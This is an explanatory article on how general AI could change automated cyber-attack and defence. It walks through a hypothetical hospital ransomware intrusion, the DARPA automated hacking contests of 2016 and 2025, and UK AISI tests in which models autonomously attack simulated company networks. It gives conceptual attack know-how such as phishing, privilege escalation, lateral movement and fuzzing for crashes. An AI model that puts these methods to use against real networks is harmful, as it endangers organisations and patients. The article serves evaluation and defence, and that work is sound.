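# Artificial general intelligence in cyber-security: what it would change in automated attack and defence

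## How attacks and defences work, and what "general" would mean

Cyber-security is the work of keeping computers and their data available to the people entitled to use them and closed to everyone else. Attackers and defenders have both automated parts of their work for decades. Fraudsters use programs to send millions of deceptive e-mails, for example, and mail providers use programs to filter them out. Almost all of these programs have been narrow tools, meaning that each does one security task, such as recognising malware (software written to do harm), and someone must rebuild or retrain it before it can do another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, including work nobody prepared it for.

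The AI models of 2026 fall somewhere between the two. What a fully general system would add depends on which parts of attack and defence still need a person.

### One attack, stage by stage

Suppose a criminal group wants a ransom from a hypothetical hospital with 2,000 computers. The group begins with reconnaissance, which means learning about the target from outside. The hospital's website lists its department heads, and a job advertisement mentions the patient-record software. Public search engines that index machines reachable from the internet list the server staff use to log in from home. After a few days, the group has a list of people to contact and machines to try to break into.

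The group can first get in through the hospital's login server or its staff. The server may have a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, equipment or settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The group may have an exploit for it, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. If the software's maker does not yet know about the vulnerability, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists. Zero-days are rare, and many attacks don't need one. In this example, a clerk in the billing office gets a message that seems to come from the IT department, follows the link to a copy of the hospital's login page, and types a password.

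That password opens the clerk's mailbox and the billing files. To go further, the group must gain privileges, meaning control of an account that can change other people's settings. It finds a maintenance program on the clerk's computer that runs with an administrator's rights and has a known flaw that the hospital has not yet fixed.

The next stage is lateral movement, which means going from the first machine to others on the same network. This stage depends on the particular victim more than any other does. Nobody, including the hospital's own staff, has an accurate map of the network. The scanners run a ten-year-old operating system, and two servers came with a laboratory that the hospital took over. The group has to work out from inside which machine holds the patient records, which holds the backups, and which accounts have access to both.

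An attack ends in theft or disruption, and this one involves both. The group copies the records, deletes the backups it can reach, encrypts what is left so that nobody can read it, and asks for money. While the records are unreadable, ambulances go to other hospitals.

Because each stage needs the one before it, small changes in skill compound. If each of the five stages independently succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 90% per stage, the figure is 59%. Repeating the attack also helps. A group with a 3% chance per try has an even chance of at least one success after 22 tries. Real tries are not independent, since a defender who notices one is better prepared for the next. Still, the calculation shows why it matters whether one system can carry out an attack from end to end, and how much each attempt costs. In *How we enhance cybersecurity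 defences before the attackers in an AGI world*, a World Economic Forum article from October 2025, Walden, Chua and Song expected AGI to change both. They wrote that it could chain the stages together, make thousands of cheap attempts, and finish in hours what once took weeks.

### The defender's work

The hospital's defenders try to find flaws before attackers do, so they need to know what machines they have and check them against published vulnerabilities. They then apply patches, which are software changes that remove vulnerabilities. A patch protects a machine only once it is installed, and much of the difficulty is in installing it. The maker may release a patch within days, but the hospital has to test it with the record system and find an hour when the ward can spare the computer. For a scanner, the hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve the change.

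Detection means searching records of logins, file changes and network traffic for the few that show an intruder's activity. Someone must then respond. Locking the clerk's account causes little disruption, but disconnecting the record system at two in the morning may endanger a patient in theatre. Recovery takes longest because staff must rebuild machines, restore data from whatever backups survive, and find out how the group got in so that it cannot return the same way.

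*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) found that most projects applying AI to cyber defence used it to detect intrusions and malware so that people could then choose how to respond, and that nobody had yet put an autonomous defence system into operational use. Its opening case shows the limits of this approach. On the eve of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia released HermeticWiper, a program that deletes the software a computer needs to start. Within hours, engineers had analysed the code and published a way to detect it. But this didn't help many of the victims, because the attackers were already inside their networks, and HermeticWiper was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war.

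### Narrow tools and their limits

Five kinds of narrow tool do much of the routine work, four of them for defenders and one for attackers.

| Tool | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Signature matching | A file or network message, and a list of patterns from known attacks | Match or no match |
| Malware classifier | Measurable features of a file | A score for its likeness to known malware |
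| Anomaly detector | A history of normal activity, then current activity | Alerts about departures from the history |
| Vulnerability scanner | A set of machines, and a database of known flaws | A report with the name and severity of each flaw |
| Phishing kit | A copied login page and a list of addresses | Passwords |

A signature is a pattern, such as a sequence of bytes, that analysts have extracted from known malware. Signature matching is fast and rarely misidentifies malware that has a signature. It cannot detect an attack that nobody has analysed, or an old one whose author has changed it enough that the signature no longer matches.

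Malware classifiers narrow that gap. Developers train them on large collections of files labelled "harmful" or "harmless", and the classifiers learn combinations of features that separate the two, so they can flag variants nobody has catalogued. Attackers can also train programs to evade classifiers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers built a program that learned by trial and error to alter malicious files so that they would get past such defences. A classifier also needs a file to score, and there was none when the hospital's attackers logged in through the ordinary login page with a valid password.

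An anomaly detector measures how unusual an event is, so it needs no examples of attacks. It would raise an alert if the clerk's account opened 4,000 patient files at three in the morning, but probably not if the account opened forty files at eleven. It might also raise alerts for a week when a new ward opens, even though most unusual events in a hospital are harmless.

Scanners find only flaws that someone has already recorded. Other programs search for unrecorded flaws, and these were the subject of public contests in 2016 and 2025. Scanners also assess each flaw in isolation. Three minor weaknesses on three machines may together give an attacker a route to the patient records, but the scanner's report will list them separately as low priority.

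On the attacker's side, the phishing kit is similarly limited. It relies on volume, sending everyone the same message, and imitates one particular login page. Once it has captured the password, it does nothing further. If the page changes or starts asking for a second proof of identity, someone must rewrite the kit.

None of these outputs can go straight into the next tool. A person reads the scanner's report, connects it with an odd login from Tuesday, rings the billing office, and decides what to do. Narrow automation has not replaced people in this connecting work.

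Detectors have a further problem, which appears even when they do their own task well. Say the hospital's systems record 1,000,000 events a day and 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises about 10 true alarms (9.9 on average) and about 10,000 false ones, and the share of alarms that are real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001,

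or about one in 1,000. At five minutes per alarm, a day's alarms would take more than a hundred eight-hour shifts to check.

The cause is the base rate, the rarity of attacks among all events. Catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000. So even a claim of 99.9% accuracy can be disputed. In a scene invented by Brundage and colleagues, a police officer takes a man away because a prediction system has flagged him, and tells him, "You can't argue with 99.9% accuracy." If the figure means that the system wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, the hospital would still get 1,000 false alarms for its ten true ones. Radanliev, Maple, Ani and David De Roure reported in 2022 that security centres built around human analysts produced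 many false alarms, missed real attacks and were easily overloaded.

A second check on each alarm would help a great deal if it used different information, such as whether the clerk is on leave or whether someone reset that password yesterday. A check that dismissed 99.9% of the false alarms and kept 99% of the true ones would leave about ten of each. But it would have to read a rota, understand an e-mail and know how the hospital runs, which none of the tools in the table can do.

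### A forecast from 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, is a useful early reference point because it covers only technology that Brundage and colleagues thought plausible within five years. They expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the character of attacks.

Their central argument is that AI can ease the trade-off attackers face between scale and effectiveness by reducing the labour an attack requires. A generic phishing message costs almost nothing to send but seldom works. Spear phishing, where the attacker studies one person and tailors a message to them, works better but takes hours of skilled effort. AI systems are often efficient, meaning that a trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, meaning that more computing power or more copies yield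 more of the same work. Where both hold, more groups can carry out the more effective attack, they can do it more often, and they can target victims who previously weren't worth the effort, such as an ordinary hospital.

The evidence at the time was thin, and no AI-based attack was known to have been publicly documented. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had shown that an automated system could write tweets tailored to individual users' interests and get a high click rate. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

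Nothing in the forecast required AGI. It assumed many separate systems, such as one to rank victims, another to write to them and another to get malware past a classifier, with people or hired services handling the steps in between. In one of its invented scenes, an AI system works out that an advertisement for model trains will tempt a certain employee, and a freelancer then writes the exploit. A general system could write the exploit itself.

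### What counts as general

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Later definitions agree that breadth matters, but differ on whom to compare the machine with and on which tasks.

The definition most useful for security separates breadth from skill. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, scores very high on performance but is still narrow. "Competent AGI" requires at least the level of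 the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as recounted in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object that a choice between only "narrow" and "general" is too coarse, and they propose five grades of breadth. Security supports their objection, because a system that could manage three of the five stages of the hospital attack would matter a good deal despite being neither narrow nor general.

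*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, adapts the tests that psychologists use on people, and weights the abilities equally. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. An average can overstate a system's overall ability, so *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes measures in which strength in one ability compensates less for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because its score for storing memories is zero.

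OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions a cruder definition based on $100 billion in profit, which would measure a company's success more than a machine's ability.

Whether a definition of general intelligence is useful for judging attack and defence depends on whom it compares the system with. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, who usually cannot break into or defend a hospital network, and they deliberately leave specialised professional know-how out of their score. A system could therefore reach 100% on their scale and be a mediocre intruder, and one that failed on memory could still be dangerous. Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled people, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

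There is no generally accepted test for whether the models of late 2026 qualify as AGI. In September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Google DeepMind was more cautious, calling AGI close, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Its head, Demis Hassabis, expected AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

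Astra's results help to explain the disagreement. It scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of practical tasks at a computer's command line. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, it scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The same model can therefore look good or nearly perfect at handling unfamiliar situations, depending on the software around it. Burnell and colleagues conclude that testers should assess the whole system, including its tools, which is clearly right for attacks because the victim faces the whole system.

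The disagreement is partly about definitions. Musser describes three views in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general though not yet very capable. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, finds that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Readers who care about breadth will agree with Agüera y Arcas, but those who want similar ability across all areas will not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) strictly applies the well-educated-adult standard and finds that the systems of 2025 fail it, because it demands parity in every ability.

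AI models have improved since 2025. In November 2026 they helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, although human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The best models of late 2026 are broad enough to be general in any ordinary sense, and in some fields they outperform nearly everyone. It is harder to establish whether their abilities are consistent enough across areas to meet the stricter definitions. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Both an intruder in an unfamiliar network and the analyst trying to find the intruder rely on these abilities.

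### Four questions for every case

A hospital needs answers to four questions about any automated attack or defence, whether or not the system behind it counts as "general".

One measure of generality is how much of an attack a single system carries out. A program that writes the message to the clerk has done part of one stage. If one model writes the message, gains privileges and finds the backups, nobody has to connect those steps, and the compounding of the five stages starts to work in its favour.

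Lohn and colleagues use the term "transferability" for how well a defensive system trained in a simulated network works in a real one that does not match it. In 2023 they judged the simulations rudimentary compared with real networks. Success on a practice network with planted flaws is weaker evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar targets than success on a network that was not set up as a test.

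Automated attacks differ in what people still do. They may choose the victim, approve each step or only collect the money. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from ability, on a scale that runs from AI as a tool under full human control to AI as a fully autonomous agent. They stress that the owner of a very capable system may still choose to limit its autonomy. Walden and colleagues include autonomy in their definition of AGI, which treats it as a property of the machine even though the owner can partly decide it.

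The effects of a general system would depend partly on who controlled it. Many of the most capable models run on their makers' computers, where the provider can close an account and use safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The maker of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, has no such control after releasing it. Control also matters in defence. A mistake in a system that one hospital runs for itself harms only that hospital. A hospital that shares a system with a thousand others benefits from what the system learns at all of them, but an attacker who gets into that system has a way into every hospital that uses it.

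## The DARPA contests of 2016 and 2025

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has held two contests in which machines had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge held its final in August 2016, before language models could write useful code. All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025, used language models. Because the tasks were similar, comparing the contests gives a rough idea of what a more general system adds to narrow tools.

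### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams registered for the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven qualified for the final. In the qualifying round, their machines had 24 hours to work on 131 unfamiliar programs with built-in vulnerabilities. The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. It ran for 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to the official log in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The machines had no connection to the outside world, so their builders could only watch.

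The game was capture the flag, in which contestants break into one another's computers to steal secret data while protecting their own. Every machine ran its own copies of the same small network services. It had the compiled programs, which people find hard to read, but not the source code that programmers write. In each round, it could attack its opponents' copies of a service and replace its own copy with a patched one. An attack succeeded if it crashed the service while controlling certain values inside the processor, or if it read four bytes from a secret area of memory. These stood in for taking over a computer and stealing data.

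Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. For each service in each round, a machine scored

availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched service failed its tests, slowed down or used more memory. Security was 2 if no opponent broke into the service and 1 if anyone did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six opponents that the machine successfully attacked. A machine that broke into three opponents while keeping its own service secure and working perfectly would therefore score 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3. Because the score multiplied these terms, a machine could not gain points by making its service ignore every message, which would keep the service secure but reduce its availability to zero.

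Patching a service took it offline for a round, much as patching can disrupt services in a hospital. Opponents also received a copy of the patched version to study.

Mayhem, a machine built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points. Xandra came second with 262,036 and Mechanical Phish third with 254,452. The scores were close partly because the machines proved only 20 of the 82 sets of programs vulnerable. Team Shellphish (2017) calculated in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that a machine that connected and did nothing would have scored 255,678, enough to take third place from their own Mechanical Phish.

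Mechanical Phish stole more flags than any other machine. But it patched nearly every service, whether or not anyone was attacking it, and lost about 17,000 points because the patching interrupted them. Its team estimated that it would have won if it had delayed each patch until after its own attack. Mayhem was offline for most of the second half. The final ranking therefore reflects strategy and luck as well as skill at finding flaws.

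### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

Every finalist used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find any that make it crash. The fuzzer starts from a valid input, changes a few bytes at random and runs the program on the result. If an altered input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Over millions of runs, the inputs reach code deeper in the program.

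A program might read a 4-byte number *x*, calculate 3*x* + 7, and fail only if the result is 1,000,000,006. Only one of the 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible values of *x* causes the failure, so random guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, or about 50 days at 1,000 tries a second. Keeping promising inputs doesn't help, because a near miss runs the same code as any other wrong guess. If the program instead checked four secret bytes one at a time, each correct byte would lead to new code, and the fuzzer could find the bytes in turn with at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries.

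Symbolic execution solves the original problem directly. It runs the program with the unknown *x* in place of an actual number, so that after the arithmetic it holds the expression 3*x* + 7. When the program compares this with 1,000,000,006, it can go two ways, and the tool records the condition for each. It gives the condition for failure to a constraint solver, which is software that solves equations:

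3*x* + 7 = 1,000,000,006, so *x* = 333,333,333.

Running the program once on that value confirms the crash.

The drawback is that each yes-or-no test can double the number of paths through a program, so thirty independent tests allow 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion. Mechanical Phish therefore let the fuzzer explore first and used symbolic execution only on the inputs that the fuzzer had kept. When it reached a branch the fuzzer had never taken, it solved for an input that would take that branch, then returned the input to the fuzzer for further changes.

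Mayhem also combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Brumley (2018) reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that fuzzing found 67% of its bugs and symbolic execution found 33%. Brumley, who led ForAllSecure, adds that these figures understate the contribution of symbolic execution, because it often reached the promising code where the fuzzer then found the flaw.

### Patches without programmers

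Mayhem patched programs in two ways. It hardened them with general protections that made many flaws harder to exploit, including undiscovered ones, and it inserted safety checks in the code where it had found a particular bug. It ran each candidate patch against tests generated from the original program, and chose between candidates by how much they slowed the program. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, keeping the flawed original could be better.

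Shellphish did not test its patches during the final because fewer than 2% had caused trouble in earlier trials. Its system, Mechanical Phish, then patched 78 of the 82 sets of programs and had to withdraw 17 patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much.

The organisers had hoped that penalties for slowness would favour precise repairs over general hardening. But the services were so small that even slight additions looked like a large overhead, so the organisers padded them with unnecessary data and calculations. Teams found the padding and removed it to offset the overhead of hardening.

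### Mayhem against people

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the human capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention. "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking," said Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, in the results announcement from DARPA (2016). Mayhem did finish last of 15, with 72,047 points against 113,555 for the winning team, PPP. But the team in fourteenth place had only 73,368, and the organisers, LegitBS (2016), noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times. The game also suited Mayhem, because LegitBS had adopted DARPA's type of challenge that year.

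Brumley built Mayhem and also mentored PPP, so he saw both sides. At one point, PPP's members suspected a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second because it could track a very complicated program state exactly. But it was a narrow tool that looked only for the types of flaw its programmers had described, whereas people can invent new types of attack, such as the timing attack, which infers a secret from how long a computer takes to answer.

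### The AI Cyber Challenge

For its next contest, DARPA used real open-source software and gave the competing systems the source code. At the semifinal, they found 22 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). They also found a real bug in SQLite3, a widely used database program. Seven of the 42 entrants went on to the final.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the final, based on the systems' code, the organisers' records and discussions with every team. The systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 tasks involving C and Java projects, including curl, which transfers files, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic and has 4.9 million lines of code. Some tasks covered a whole project and others only a recent change. Organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, modelling them on past flaws but making most of them new so that language models couldn't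 rely on memorised answers.

Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second. The winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), says the systems could reach almost nothing on the internet except approved commercial models. The systems did not attack one another. A system scored up to 2 points for an input that made a program malfunction, up to 6 for a patch, and up to 7 for correctly linking its findings about one flaw, but it could lose 7 for an incorrect link.

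In six systems, a language model read the code and produced starting inputs for the fuzzer, usually by writing a short program to generate them. When the fuzzer got stuck at a check, some systems used the model to generate an input that would pass it. Five systems also used models to write inputs meant to crash the program, and gave the failed attempts to the fuzzer in case a small change would make them work.

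According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

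DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" is any single success, such as a crashing input or a patch. The same slides give total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, that would have bought about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, correct and incorrect, after removing duplicates. The $152 average probably counts duplicates, since one malfunctioning system produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw.

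Dividing the total by the 43 planted vulnerabilities that at least one system patched gives a more useful figure, about $8,300 each. The winning system, Atlantis, spent $103,000 and submitted 31 correct patches, or about $3,300 per patch. Both figures are well above $152 but within the range that DARPA gives for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw.

### What language models added

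Zhang and colleagues later ran plain fuzzing on the planted vulnerabilities, for up to six hours per test program, to separate the contribution of language models from that of fuzzing. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the finalists' systems each found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that plain fuzzing had missed. The researchers give language models most of the credit for these finds, because three of the six systems consisted mainly of basic fuzzing and a language model.

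The models' advantage was that they could read code. Of the 22 vulnerabilities that at least one system found but plain fuzzing missed, 15 were in tasks about a recent code change, where a model could study the new lines and work out what input would make them fail. Models also learned file formats from the source code. A fuzzer that randomly alters a spreadsheet usually produces a file that the program rejects at once, whereas a model can write a valid spreadsheet with one harmful entry.

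Symbolic execution was central to Mayhem, but only Atlantis used a form of it in 2025. Language models seem to have largely replaced it for getting past difficult checks, though they are less exact. Every system missed two flaws in curl whose triggering inputs had to go through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling, because the models' small errors accumulated from step to step. A constraint solver doesn't make such errors, although it may take too long to find an answer.

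Fuzzing also remained more reliable than a model's judgement, because a crash that anyone can reproduce proves there is a fault. The organisers gave the systems 13 reports of possible vulnerabilities to assess, five of which were false. Two systems that relied mainly on a model's judgement got 10 and 9 right.

### Patches that pass their tests and are wrong

Language models made a larger difference to patching. A model could find the cause of a crash in the source code and rewrite the faulty lines instead of adding general protections around them. Atlantis ran eight different patching agents and stopped when one produced a valid patch.

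Most systems checked a patch by rebuilding the program, confirming that the crashing input no longer crashed it, and running the project's own tests. If the patch failed, the model received the error and tried again.

Many bad patches pass these checks. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted vulnerabilities to two simpler agents and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts found that 20 of 53 patches (38%) were wrong for Claude Code, a general coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and 26 of 57 (46%) for MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent from the winning team. Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions but didn't fix its cause. One removed a crash from an image program but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

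The best finalists did better, but 16% of the patches from Atlantis and 21% of those from Buttercup, the runner-up, were wrong. All 11 patches from Artiphishell were correct. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which probably helped, though it may also have faced easier flaws. A hospital that installed patches based on automatic tests alone would have taken a considerable risk in 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe the flaw-finding and repair of newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview from 2026, as striking, so error rates have probably fallen since then.

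Reliability affected the ranking more than skill at finding and patching flaws. Atlantis scored 392.8 points and Buttercup 219.4, and most of that gap came from Atlantis staying in operation. Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space, and running out of space probably stopped both Buttercup and the system that came third. Zhang and colleagues estimate that plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. An engineer could have fixed a full disk in minutes, but the systems could not recover from such an ordinary fault on their own.

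### Contest software and real networks

Each machine combined finding a flaw, proving it and writing a patch, which normally takes several tools and a person. The 2016 machines also wrote exploits and decided when to install their patches. The 2025 contest accepted a crash as proof and did not include installing patches. Neither contest involved choosing a victim, deceiving a billing clerk or finding a way through a network, so each tested only a small part of the hospital attack.

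Contest software is simpler than what a real attacker or defender faces. In 2016 the programs ran on a purpose-built operating system that had no way to store files and offered only seven basic functions, compared with hundreds in Linux. Price and colleagues acknowledge that the services were much smaller than most real ones. But some reproduced serious flaws. Cromulence, a company that wrote challenges for the contest, described one in terms of a Windows vulnerability that let malware run from a USB stick as soon as Windows displayed an icon.

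Walker answered in DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) by comparing the event to the Wright brothers' first flight, which also covered only a short distance. That is a reasonable defence of a proof of principle, but it does not show that the machines would work on ordinary software. Brumley had better evidence from a separate study, in which his group ran an earlier version of Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, for about five minutes each. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that gave control of a command line.

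DARPA used real software in the 2025 contest. It then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source projects, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. It is therefore no longer plausible that such systems work only on artificial programs.

Even when the contests used real programs, they did not use real networks. *Cyber Autonomy* (Ko, 2020) divides the time a flaw stays open into three stages: finding and announcing it, writing the patch, and installing the patch on working systems. The contests greatly shortened the first two stages, but installation took 39 days on average in the figures Ko cites from 2018. Researchers have since tested AI models on whole attacks against simulated networks, which is closer to what an attacker does on a real one.

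Nobody intervened while the machines were competing, but engineers had spent years building them. For the 2025 final, the organisers also chose the projects and supplied the small test programs that a fuzzer uses to feed inputs to each one, so the systems did not have to work out how to run unfamiliar software. People were more involved outside the contests. The US Army, Navy and Air Force later adopted Mayhem, which Brumley described as an aid to experts and not a replacement for them, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*.

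The two contests differed in who controlled the systems. In 2016 each team's machine contained everything it needed, and DARPA's referee launched its attacks and installed its patches. The 2025 finalists agreed to publish their systems, so anyone can now download Atlantis, whether to defend software or to look for ways into it. But the 2025 systems depend on language models that run on other companies' computers, and those companies could cut off access. About 94% of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The teams had little reason to use an open-weight model instead. Only Atlantis used one, and only to help select the code that its patching agents should read.

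## Tests of whole attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether a single AI model can attack a whole network. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, gives a model hacking tools and a goal, and lets it work without human help. The best model of February 2026 got about halfway through a weakly defended range. By the end of November, two models had broken into a much more secure range in every run they finished.

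### The Last Ones

The weakly defended range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate parts of the network). AISI planted vulnerabilities that allow a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the whole attack.

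The model starts with access to the network, as if an attacker had already tricked the hospital's billing clerk. The range therefore mainly tests whether the model can gain privileges and move laterally. A run ends when the model completes the last step or has used 100 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. AISI usually gives each model ten runs. It reports the average number of steps completed and how many runs reached the end.

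Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete it.

| Test reported | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
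| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 1 of 10 |

The April figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and both May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

The averages understate how much changed between February and April. Most of Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 came from its three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

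With ten runs per model, the rise from three complete attacks to six could be due to chance. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs. Cooling Tower includes computers that control industrial machinery. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems before reaching those computers.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from a Beijing company. It completed the simulated network attack once, in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The two institutes still judged it well below the leading models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Even so, an open-weight model had completed the attack little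 more than three months after the first model did.

AISI also gives models short tasks that test one skill at a time, such as working out what a compiled program does. It times human experts on some of these tasks and estimates the time for the rest. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The tasks were therefore too easy to measure how much better it was than its predecessors.

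### What an attempt costs

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) calculated that a run using all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. For comparison, twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

These prices are per attempt, and the cheap attempts did not get far. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a mid-range Anthropic model released seven months before it. Still, $2,000 would pay for about 1,700 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with no particular target could try the first few steps on many companies and spend more only where those steps worked. At such prices, the models' abilities limit attackers much more than cost does.

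### From a known flaw to a working exploit

ExploitGym, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, which is one skill that many attacks need. Its 898 tasks are built from real vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%).

Finding a flaw is a different job. Suppose the hospital's appointment program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a patient's name and never checks the length. A 100-byte name overwrites the next 36 bytes and crashes the program. A fuzzer could find this flaw by sending long names, and the crash would have counted as proof of it in the 2025 DARPA contest.

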